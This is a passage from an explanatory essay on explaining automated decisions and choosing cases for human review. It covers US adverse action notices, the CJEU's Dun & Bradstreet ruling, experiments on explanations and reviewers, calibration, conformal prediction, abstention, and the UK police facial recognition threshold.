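The lender also has some freedom in selecting the reasons. One method in the commentary compares the applicant, factor by factor, with people who only just passed, and another compares her with all applicants. In both, the lender reports the factors on which she fell furthest below the group's average, but the reasons can differ. In the example, the people who only just pass, at 0.18, have an adequate income and a missed payment, so compared with them the applicant falls short only on income. If low incomes are common among all applicants and missed payments are rare, the second method puts the missed payment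 first. With two factors the lender can list both, but with fifty it has to choose. Both methods also assume that each factor has its own score, as in an additive model. The lender's model has an interaction, so the factors involved don't each have a single score to compare.

Lenders have little official help with this problem. Skadden's *CFPB Applies Adverse Action Notification Requirement* (2024) notes that the commentary had not changed materially in more than 20 years and had not been updated for AI models. The CFPB had addressed complex models in separate circulars, one of which stated that lenders may not use complex algorithms if this leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, as the ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) reported. In a 2023 circular, the CFPB wrote that adverse action notices help to identify discrimination and allow people to improve their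 credit status or get mistakes corrected.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*), along with 65 other documents. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) explains how lawyers can still use such documents in court. The withdrawal removed an interpretation but left the statute and Regulation B in place, so a lender with an opaque model must still give applicants accurate reasons.

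The changes of 2026 mainly affect what a regulator can do with those reasons. In April the CFPB removed the "effects test" from Regulation B and stated that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability, which is liability for a policy that has discriminatory effects, even unintended ones, and no legitimate business justification. The rule took effect on 21 July, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The summary in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* mentions no change to adverse action notices. In May another rule removed the reasons for refusal from the data lenders report about small-business loans. So a business owner still gets reasons, but an outside auditor loses a way to compare them across thousands of cases, and a regulator who finds a disparity has a weaker standard to judge it by.

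The April rule faces at least two lawsuits. The National Fair Housing Alliance brought one, *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026), and the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the other in October (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). Bank supervisors are also giving more attention to AI. PYMNTS reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending practices. It also reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, is giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI. The advocacy group Better Markets objects that the framework omits the fair-lending risks that arise when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*,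 2026).

### "Meaningful information" in European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect them. Lawyers disputed for years whether this was a right to an explanation, until the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled the question in a case about a €10-a-month mobile phone contract.

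The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) recounts that a phone company in Austria refused a customer, CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic involved, but the agency claimed a trade secret. It had told CK her score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". This information suggested that her credit standing was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the explanation was inadequate. The agency supplied nothing more, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that the agency had done enough.

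CK went back to court, where an expert listed what the agency should disclose. The list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value given to each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. So that CK could check all this, the expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year, which is roughly what an auditor would ask for.

The CJEU held that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation" of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The purpose is to let them express their point of view and contest the decision, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the system does not excuse the operator from giving an explanation.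 For a credit profile, the CJEU suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result, which is essentially a counterfactual explanation. The agency also had to explain how it arrived at the actual profile if that differed from the result it had given CK.

The CJEU ruled that an operator that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs the interests in the particular case and determines how much the person may see. The same procedure applies if an explanation contains other people's personal data. Austrian law had, as a rule, excluded access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the CJEU ruled this out because a member state cannot fix the result of the balancing in advance.

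Under this arrangement, CK gets an account she can understand, and a body with a duty of confidentiality can examine what she may not see. This works only if that body has the time and skill to examine a scoring model and somebody enforces the result. The Luxembourg ruling came more than five years after the Austrian judgment of 2019, and the Viennese court then still had to apply it.

The right covers more lenders than the phrase "solely automated" suggests. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. A lender therefore cannot avoid the rule by having an employee issue a decision that a credit agency has in effect already made.

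### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions in which a person plays a larger part. It applies when an operator bases a decision on the output of a system the Act lists as high-risk, a category that includes most systems for assessing creditworthiness. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone who believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the operator for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

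Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation, so a fully automated refusal still falls under the GDPR. If a loan officer instead reads the applicant's score of 0.30 along with her file and then decides, an explanation of the system's role would have to cover how much the score counted and whether the officer was free to depart from it. The main elements of the decision would presumably include the officer's own reasons, which no attribution method can supply. The article does not require the operator to reveal the model's inner workings, and its wording leaves open whether a list of factors would be enough.

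Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 was to apply from 2 August 2026. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's main rules on high-risk systems, including the rules that define them.

### Two letters to the refused applicant

The lender in the example could send this letter:

> We are unable to approve your application. The principal reasons for our decision are: income; payment history.

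The letter probably satisfies US law once the lender adds the standard statement about discrimination, since the reasons are specific enough, accurate and drawn from the factors scored. But she cannot tell which income figure the lender used or which payment it means, so she cannot spot an error. She might also conclude that she has to fix both problems, although an adequate income alone would have been enough. The letter also falls short of the CJEU's standard, because it does not describe how the lender used her data to reach the result.

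A better letter, with invented details, might read:

> We have refused your application. A computer model estimated a 30% risk that you would not repay, and we refuse applications above 20%. No employee reviewed this decision. The estimate was higher because of the annual income of $26,000 on your application form and a credit card payment that your bank reported to the credit bureau as missed in March. It would have been 18% with an income of $32,000, or 16% without the missed payment, and either change alone would have been enough for approval. If you reapply within six months with an income of $32,000 and no other changes, we will approve the loan. If either fact is wrong, you can send us evidence and we will recalculate the estimate. If both are right but you think we should not hold them against you, you can ask for a review by a loan officer who has the authority to approve your application.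 We enclose a list of all the other information we used.

This letter supplies the content for the first three uses. She can check the facts using the figures and their sources, treat the income condition as a target, and contest the threshold through the review the letter offers. The list is enclosed because the two main reasons may leave out a wrong fact. The letter still doesn't justify the 20% threshold, which she would have to raise with the loan officer. The letter is of little use to an auditor because it doesn't show whether the model treats other applicants differently.

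The letter also reveals three of the model's scores, and a competitor who collected thousands of such letters could learn a lot about the model. Under the CJEU's ruling, a lender can raise that objection, but it must take the objection to an authority or a court instead of leaving the figures out.

### Whether explanations help reviewers

If the applicant asks for a review, the loan officer will probably see the model's score and an explanation of it. The explanation is meant to help the officer trust the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Researchers have tested many times whether explanations do this, mostly with medical staff and online volunteers.

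In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States to diagnose patients who had acute respiratory failure, using written cases with chest X-rays. Without AI, the participants were right 73.0% of the time. They then saw predictions from a standard model and from deliberately biased models, one of which tended to find pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. A randomly chosen half of the participants also saw heat maps that marked the parts of the X-ray the model had relied on.

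| Model | Change in accuracy, prediction only | Change in accuracy, prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 percentage points | +4.4 percentage points |
| Biased | −11.3 percentage points | −9.1 percentage points |

The biased predictions did far more harm than the standard ones did good, and the explanations reduced that harm very little. When the predictions were biased, adding explanations made a difference of 2.3 points before rounding (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the trial is compatible with a modest benefit or none. The heat maps could have alerted participants that the model was relying on irrelevant features, but most participants evidently did not read them that way.

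A more persuasive explanation may simply make people agree with the system more often. In *Care to Explain?* (2024), Prinster, Mahmood, Saria and colleagues gave 220 physicians chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI system. Some physicians saw the suspicious area marked on the image, and others saw a comparison with similar past cases. When the advice was correct, physicians who saw the marked area were right 92.8% of the time, against 85.3% for the others. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell to 23.6% with the marked area and 26.1% with the comparison. Marking the area therefore worked better only when the advice was correct, and neither kind of explanation protected the physicians from bad advice.

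Averages can also hide differences between reviewers. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn, Gal and colleagues (2025) asked ten sonographers to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. A model's predictions reduced their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding explanations reduced it to 14.3 days, but this further reduction was not statistically significant, and some sonographers did worse with explanations than without them. Ten people are too few to establish who benefits, and a lender with only a few reviewers would face the same uncertainty.

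In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone (an effect of −0.23 standard deviations). Whether the AI explained its output made no significant difference. However, in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), Atf and Lewis analysed 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. Greater trust is useful only if it rises more for good advice than for bad.

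Making a model readable can make its users less likely to notice its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein, Hofman and colleagues (2021) had 3,800 participants estimate apartment prices with the help of a model whose workings they either could or could not see. Those who could see them were better at predicting what a simple model would do but worse at noticing when a model had made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to deal with. This weakens one argument for Rudin's readable models, that their users will notice errors. It does not affect the argument that such models help a team find and correct faults in the data, a different task for which the team has much more time.

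### When a reviewer can catch an error

Explanations do help in some conditions. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2023) report five experiments in which 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with advice from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. In hard mazes, an explanation that made the answer easy to check made people less likely to accept wrong advice. In easy mazes it made little difference, since people could check the answer without it. Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret this to mean that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, and that an explanation works by reducing the effort.

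Fok and Weld (2023) similarly argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets someone verify the AI's answer. An explanation that shows the path through a maze does this, but most attributions describe the model and leave the reviewer to work out whether the answer is right.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Sunnie Kim, Vaughan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from an experiment in which 308 people answered questions with the help of a language model's responses. Explanations made them rely more on both correct and incorrect responses. They relied less on incorrect responses that came with sources or had explanations that contradicted themselves, since either gave them something to check.

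This suggests that a statement such as "unpaid debt of $900, reported by the credit bureau" is more useful to the loan officer than a Shapley share of 0.11 for the missed payment, because the officer can check the debt against the applicant's receipt but has nothing to check the 0.11 against. Nobody can verify from the applicant's file that she will default, so an explanation can help the officer find a wrong input but is little help in finding a wrong prediction.

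Discrimination is even harder to catch in this way. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler, Nguyen and Daumé (2024) studied simulated lending decisions. Explanations helped people notice when a model used a protected characteristic directly, but not when the bias worked through a proxy, a feature that correlates with the characteristic. Either way, explanations tended to make people agree more with the model's biased predictions. Telling participants about the correlation helped them notice bias that worked through a proxy. Finding such a correlation requires analysing many cases, so the officer would need audit results before the explanation of a single refusal could reveal much about discrimination.

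### Reasons without better decisions

One reply to these results is that people are owed explanations whether or not explanations make decisions more accurate. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) bases this right on an interest in informed self-advocacy, people's ability to represent their interests to the institutions that govern their lives and to act within those institutions. A loan applicant who does not know the lender's rules cannot plan around them or argue that they are unfair. The applicant still has this interest even if the lender's model makes fewer mistakes than any loan officer would.

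*No Right to an Explanation* (Karlan and Kugelberg, 2025) argues instead that the most plausible versions of the right are superfluous, impossible to satisfy or, on balance, harmful to society. The objection has some force where providing an explanation would require a much less accurate model, because the people that model would wrongly refuse also have an interest in the outcome. It has less force for the letter above, which the lender can produce without switching to a simpler model.

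The experiments also leave out most of what the applicant can do. They tested whether a reviewer with a fixed set of facts would judge a case better, but an applicant knows things that are not in the file, such as whether she settled the debt. CK's case, for example, depended partly on a contradiction between the good credit standing the agency had described to her and the refusal she received.

However, the argument from self-advocacy holds only if the reasons given are true. If several attributions conflict and the lender sends the applicant whichever one it prefers, she may spend a year addressing something that had little effect on her score, which leaves her worse off than if the lender had told her nothing.

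## Confidence measures and the choice of cases for human review

The lender's own model estimated that the refused applicant had a 70% chance of repaying. People use the word "confidence" for at least three different quantities, and they lead to different conclusions about whether the system was unsure enough that it should have passed her case to a person.

### A probability, a decision and an interval

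The 0.30 on her file is a predicted probability of default. Confidence in the decision is how sure the lender can be that refusing her is the better choice, given what each kind of mistake costs. A confidence interval is a range that shows how precisely the data determine an estimate. New and Castro (2018), in *How Policymakers Can Foster Algorithmic Accountability*, say that confidence measures are "also known as confidence intervals", which conflates quantities that can differ widely in the same case.

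The costs explain why the lender refuses someone who will probably repay. Suppose it earns one unit on a loan that the borrower repays and loses four units on a default. If the probability of default is *p*, its expected profit on the loan is

$$(1-p)\times 1-p\times 4=1-5p$$

The lender's expected gain is positive only if *p* is below 1/(1+4) = 0.20, which is the lender's threshold. At 0.30 the lender would lose half a unit on average. If the 0.30 is accurate, the lender can be quite sure that refusing her is the right financial decision for itself, even though most people like her would repay.

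The calculation leaves out the cost to the applicant. If a wrongful refusal also costs her one unit, and the lender gives her loss the same weight as its own, lending is the better choice whenever *p* is below 2/(2+4), or about 0.33. She would then get the loan. (Counting the harm that a default does to the borrower would lower the threshold again.) A lender that uses the calculation to justify a threshold of 0.20 must therefore also justify its choice of which costs to include.

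The confidence interval is narrower when there is more evidence. Suppose the lender's records contain 400 past borrowers like her, of whom 120 defaulted. The usual 95% interval runs from about 0.26 to 0.34, entirely above the threshold. With only 20 such borrowers and six defaults, the estimate is still 0.30, but the interval runs from about 0.10 to 0.50. The 95% means that if the lender repeated the sampling many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

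On the best estimate, refusing the loan is the better decision in both situations, but in the second a little more information could easily reverse it. Statisticians call uncertainty epistemic if more information would remove it and aleatoric if it would remain. A loan officer may reduce epistemic uncertainty by asking for bank statements, but nobody can do much about aleatoric uncertainty, such as whether the applicant will lose her job next year. So a probability near 50% is a poor guide to which cases a person should review.

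### Whether the stated probabilities are right

All of this assumes that a score of 0.30 means a 30% chance of default. A model is calibrated if, among all the cases it gives a particular probability, the predicted outcome occurs in that proportion. To test this, the lender needs outcomes for people across the whole range of scores, but it normally has none for applicants it refused. Suppose it once accepted 1,000 applicants regardless of their scores and waited to see who defaulted.

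| Predicted risk | Applicants | Average prediction | Observed default rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | 500 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 250 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 0.20 to 0.40 | 150 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Above 0.40 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

A reliability diagram plots the third column on the horizontal axis and the fourth on the vertical. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Here the point for the applicant's group lies well below it because the model overstates the group's risk.

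The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average gap, weighted by how many cases each row contains:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|o_b-p_b\bigr|$$

Here *N* is the number of cases, *B* the number of rows (usually called bins), *n* the number of cases in a bin, *o* the observed rate and *p* the average prediction. The formula gives 0.0305 for the table. A developer could truthfully advertise an average error of three percentage points, although the error is four times as large in the one bin where it changes the decision. People in that bin defaulted at a rate of 0.18, which is below the threshold. The bin has 150 people, so the 95% interval for that rate is roughly 0.12 to 0.24. The trial is therefore good evidence that the average prediction of 0.30 is too high, but weaker evidence that the lender should have accepted these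 people.

ECE also changes with the choice of bins, and Kumar, Liang and Ma showed in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) that binning can make a model look better calibrated than it is. Nor does a low ECE make a model useful. If the lender's model gave every applicant a risk of 0.147, the overall default rate in the trial, its ECE would be zero, but it could not tell one applicant from another.

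Developers can often repair poor calibration without retraining the model. They take cases that the model did not learn from and fit a rule that converts its raw scores into observed frequencies. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve. Isotonic regression fits a series of steps that may never go down, which in this table would simply replace each average prediction with the observed rate, so the applicant's 0.30 would become 0.18. Temperature scaling converts each probability to log-odds, divides by a single number *T* and converts back:

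$$q=\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

where σ is the function that turns log-odds back into a probability. A *T* above 1 makes predictions less extreme. One number cannot fix every pattern of error, however. A *T* of 0.56 would turn 0.30 into 0.18, but it would also turn 0.15 into about 0.04, which was close to correct before.

Temperature scaling works well for neural networks that are uniformly overconfident. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss, Sun and Weinberger found that modern networks were often much more overconfident than older, smaller ones. For one image classifier, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from about 16.5% to 1.3%. But the correction holds only while new cases resemble those used to fit it. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) tested this by gradually corrupting or changing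 the data, and found that calibration deteriorated despite temperature scaling on the original data. A lender that calibrated its model before a recession would have to check the calibration again during one.

A model can also be calibrated overall but not for a particular group, if it overstates the risk of some people and understates that of others. Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018) proposed a stricter standard in *Multicalibration*. The standard requires calibration within every group that a specified class of tests can pick out, including overlapping groups, but someone still has to choose the class of tests.

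### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses the probabilities, without trying to correct them, to produce a set of possible outcomes that contains the true one with a chosen frequency. Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer developed the theory in *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005). The most common version, split conformal prediction, works with almost any model. For a target of 90%, the lender would proceed as follows.

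1. It trains the model on some of its past loans and sets aside others, say 999, as a calibration set.
2. For each loan in the calibration set, it calculates how surprising the outcome was: 1 minus the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. If the model gave a 12% risk of default and the borrower defaulted, the surprise is 0.88.
3. It sorts the 999 values and finds the one in position (999 + 1) × 0.90 = 900, counting from the smallest. Suppose this value is 0.72.
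4. For a new applicant, it includes every outcome whose surprise would be at most 0.72, which means every outcome to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.28.

The refused applicant has a 0.30 probability of default and a 0.70 probability of repaying. Both probabilities pass the threshold, so her set is {repay, default}, which rules out neither outcome. An applicant with a 0.12 probability of default has the set {repay}, because 0.12 does not pass the threshold.

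If *C*(*X*) is the set for a new case *X*, *Y* its true outcome, *n* the size of the calibration set and 1 − α the target, then

$$P\bigl(Y\in C(X)\bigr)\ge 1-\alpha$$

If no two surprise values are equal, the probability also exceeds the target by at most 1/(*n* + 1). The guarantee holds even if the model is bad, although a bad model will produce many sets that contain every outcome. The guarantee holds because the new case's surprise value is equally likely to have any rank when placed among the 999 others, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900 of the 1,000.

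That reasoning requires exchangeable data, meaning that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. A recession breaks this assumption, as does an advertising campaign that attracts a new kind of borrower. The assumption also fails if the lender calibrates the method only on people it previously accepted and then applies it to all applicants.

Even with exchangeable data, the guarantee holds only on average. Suppose one group makes up 80% of applicants, and the sets contain the true outcome for 95% of that group and 70% of the remaining applicants. The average is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90, the guaranteed level. Of 10,000 applicants, the sets would be wrong for 400 of the 8,000 people in the larger group and 600 of the 2,000 in the smaller one.

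The lender could calibrate each group separately, as Romano, Barber, Sabatti and Candès proposed in *With Malice Toward None* (2020). This requires enough data on each group and a record of each applicant's group, but US credit law often prevents lenders from collecting characteristics such as race. The lender cannot extend this approach to individuals, because Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani proved in *The Limits of Distribution-Free Conditional Predictive Inference* (2019) that no method can guarantee useful coverage for every possible applicant without further assumptions about the data. An applicant therefore cannot assume that the "90%" applies to her own case.

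The sets also do not reflect costs. An applicant with a 0.25 risk of default gets the set {repay} because her risk is below the 0.28 needed to include default, but the lender refuses her because 0.25 is above its threshold for refusing a loan.

### Sending the unclear cases to a person

Operators mainly want confidence measures so that they can automate clear cases and send the rest to a person. Computer scientists call this abstention or selective prediction. New and Castro give the example of a bank that sends a payment to a human reviewer, instead of blocking it automatically, if its system is only 80% confident that the payment is fraudulent. They consider this a relatively simple way to make sure that the system acts as intended.

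Using confidence figures to choose cases for human review is simple only if the figures are accurate. Suppose a bank's system flags payments as 80% likely to be fraudulent, but only half of them are. Of every 1,000 such flags, 500 delay a legitimate customer, whereas the bank expected 200. The error also affects the reviewer's judgement. Say the reviewer discovers that the customer's phone was in the same shop as the card, which is three times as common for legitimate payments as for fraudulent ones. This evidence reduces the probability of fraud to 57% if the reviewer starts from 80%, but to 25% if the reviewer starts from the true 50%. Even a careful reviewer who trusts the displayed figure will therefore wrongly conclude that fraud is more likely than not.

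The reviewer at least sees those payments. If the system is equally overconfident when it gives high risk scores, the bank automatically blocks many legitimate payments and no employee ever looks at them. A fraudulent payment that the system scores at 5% risk goes through without review. To discover these errors, the bank also has to send reviewers a random sample of the apparently clear cases.

The choice of cases for review should also depend on how good the reviewers are. Suppose the lender's loan officers approve 80% of the applicants who would repay and 30% of those who would default, and a review costs a tenth of the profit on a good loan. The expected value of a review is then

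$$0.8(1-p)-0.3\times 4p-0.1=0.7-2p$$

Review is better than refusing automatically if *p* is below 0.35, and better than accepting automatically (1 − 5*p*) if *p* is above 0.10. The lender should therefore review everyone between 0.10 and 0.35, including the refused applicant. If the officers approved 40% of the applicants who would default, the range would shrink to about 0.12 to 0.29 and she would no longer get a review, although nothing about her or the model would have changed. Few operators measure their reviewers' accuracy well enough to do this calculation.

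Routing by score can work well in practice. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with about 80,000 women, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) used an AI risk score to decide whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram. Two radiologists read every mammogram in the comparison group. *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Screen Reading versus Standard Double Reading* reports that radiologists detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.1 in the comparison group, and had 44% fewer readings to do in the AI group. The radiologists also saw the AI's marks on the images, so the benefit did not come from routing alone. At least one radiologist looked at every mammogram, a safeguard that is missing when lenders automate their clear cases.

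### When abstention widens the gaps

Abstention improves average accuracy by removing the cases in which the model is least confident, but it can lower accuracy for a group in which the model is confidently wrong. The average can hide this harm when the group is small. For example, a model that predicts correctly for 90% of a group of 9,000 people and 40% of a group of 1,000 is 85% accurate overall.

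| | Correct and confident | Correct but unsure | Wrong but unsure | Wrong and confident | Accuracy before abstention | Accuracy after abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 7,500 | 600 | 600 | 300 | 90% | 96% |
| Smaller group | 200 | 200 | 100 | 500 | 40% | 29% |
| Everyone | 7,700 | 800 | 700 | 800 | 85% | 91% |

Jones, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020) found this pattern in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, which examined five datasets of images and text. In one, a model was trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds using photographs in which most waterbirds appeared against water. It learned to rely on the background and often classified waterbirds on land as landbirds with high confidence. Across the datasets, abstention generally increased average accuracy but widened the gaps between groups, and accuracy for some groups fell as the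 model abstained more. Their mathematical analysis indicates that abstention tends to magnify any gap that exists when the model decides every case. They therefore also trained models to perform about equally well on every group without abstention, and for these models abstention improved accuracy for all groups.

Other researchers have tried to change how models abstain. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency*, train the model so that a given score means the same thing for every group, which should make accuracy rise for all groups as the model abstains more often. *Fair Classifiers that Abstain without Harm* (Yin, Ton and colleagues, 2023) instead adds a second model to an existing classifier. The second model must choose the cases on which to abstain so that differences between groups stay within a limit and no group's accuracy falls. Both methods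 need data on group membership, at least during training.

Neither method ensures that the people who receive the difficult cases will decide them well. In *Predict Responsibly* (2018), Madras, Pitassi and Zemel argued that a system should learn when to defer to a particular decision-maker from that person's record, including their biases. If loan officers are harsher than the model towards applicants with short credit histories, sending those applicants to an officer does not help them, however low the model's confidence is.

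### The threshold in British police searches

Police in the UK raised the match threshold of a facial recognition system because of unequal error rates, then lowered it again within weeks. The system searches the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million photographs of people in custody. Officers submit an image of an unknown suspect, for instance from CCTV, and Cognitec software gives each stored face a similarity score and returns the best matches above the threshold. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), forces run around 25,000 searches a month. A trained operator compares the results with the image by eye, and an investigating officer then reviews any match the operator confirms, along with the other evidence. The Home Office says that the police treat the results as intelligence and never make a decision on them alone.

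A similarity score of 0.80 does not mean that two photographs have an 80% chance of showing the same person, and different companies' software uses different scales, so only a test can establish what effect a given threshold has. The Home Office commissioned such a test from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, which published the results in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025).

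The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 images, nearly all real custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White people and of women and men. In 3,914 searches the person was not in the database, so the system should have returned nobody. The next table shows the percentage of these searches that returned at least one wrong face. At a threshold of 0.90, no search returned a wrong face.

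| Person in the submitted image | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 32.6 | 13.1 | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| Women | 41.7 | 18.7 | 3.8 | 0.4 |
| Men | 23.2 | 7.3 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Asian | 43.7 | 18.6 | 4.0 | 0.2 |
| Black | 51.0 | 23.7 | 5.5 | 0.6 |
| White | 11.6 | 2.4 | 0.04 | 0.0 |
| Asian women | 48.0 | 20.9 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Asian men | 38.6 | 15.8 | 5.3 | 0.4 |
| Black women | 71.6 | 38.5 | 9.9 | 1.2 |
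| Black men | 26.8 | 6.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| White women | 14.9 | 3.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| White men | 8.4 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Age 12–20 | 33.8 | 13.5 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| Age 21–29 | 44.5 | 20.0 | 5.2 | 0.7 |
| Age 30–41 | 36.9 | 15.2 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| Age 42–76 | 15.7 | 3.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

At a threshold of 0.80, a search for a Black woman was about 100 times as likely to return a wrong face as a search for a White woman. The test included only 60 Black women, so their error rate of 9.9% has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, but the difference between their rate and that of Black men is far too large to be due to chance. At 0.70, the ratio between Black and White women falls to about five, while the gap grows from 10 percentage points to 57. The lower threshold could therefore look fairer in a summary that reports only ratios and less fair in one that reports only differences.

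In another 3,513 searches, the person was in the database. The percentages below are for searches in which the right person was among the top two results.

| Person in the submitted image | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 99.8 | 99.5 | 99.0 | 97.4 | 91.9 |
| Asian | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 97.9 |
| Black | 99.8 | 99.5 | 99.2 | 96.8 | 86.9 |
| White | 99.7 | 99.1 | 98.7 | 96.9 | 91.3 |
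| Black women | 99.7 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 98.0 | 90.1 |
| Black men | 99.9 | 99.5 | 98.9 | 95.3 | 83.0 |

At the strictest threshold, the system returns no wrong faces but misses 13% of Black people who are in the database, compared with 2% of Asian people. A miss may leave a suspect unidentified. A wrong match harms someone else, whose custody photograph resembles the suspect and who, as the National Physical Laboratory notes, could become a potential suspect. That person usually belongs to the same demographic group as the person in the submitted image.

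The harm therefore also depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory estimated that, at 0.70, if searches followed the pattern of arrests in England and Wales, Black women would make up 9% of the top-ranked wrong matches and White men 29%. But in the arrest figures it used, Black women account for only about 1% of arrests and White men for 69%. Real error rates may well be higher than the laboratory's, since police images are often worse than the volunteers' photographs and a database of 19 million faces contains many more lookalikes.

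The Home Office received draft findings in March 2024, and its ministers learned of the bias in October 2024, according to a written answer to Parliament by the minister Sarah Jones (2026), in *Police*. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, used documents of the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) to reconstruct what the police did. Police chiefs heard about the bias in September 2024, and the NPCC ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced it. The proportion of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the NPCC reversed the decision the following month. In its documents, the NPCC acknowledged that the higher threshold had reduced the impact of bias by race, age and gender, but described "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

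Potential matches include wrong faces, so the fall from 56% to 14% does not show how many useful leads the police lost. In the laboratory's test, even the 0.90 threshold kept 92% of the true matches, which would suggest that most of the lost leads were wrong. But true matches also get lower scores when CCTV images are blurred, and the police may have lost many of those. To find out, the NPCC would have had to follow up a sample of the leads that the higher threshold removed. The reported complaints concern the number and usefulness of results, which matter to the police. The people in the database, who are the ones harmed by a wrong match, had no say in the threshold, much like the applicant whose losses the lender ignored when setting its own.

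The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use, but the Home Office says that, at the operational setting, the system finds a person who is in the database in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's results, the system reaches that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, where at least one in ten searches for a Black woman who is not in the database returns a wrong face. The Home Office describes this as a problem "in a limited set of circumstances".

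No outside body could challenge the decision at the time. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the previous week, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. By then, more than a year had passed since the NPCC raised and lowered the threshold.

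The Home Office defended the searches by saying that trained people check every match. According to NPCC documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025, but nobody knew how many people the police had questioned by mistake. The Home Office asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to investigate. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, summarises the findings. In the year to March 2026, police ran 291,341 searches and 74% returned at least one possible match, which suggests that the stricter threshold was still not in use. Some officers relied too heavily on possible matches and did not check them sufficiently. Forces also did not always record their use of the system, so a person could become a suspect without any record of the reason. Without such records, the absence of reported wrongful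 arrests is weak evidence that the human checks work.

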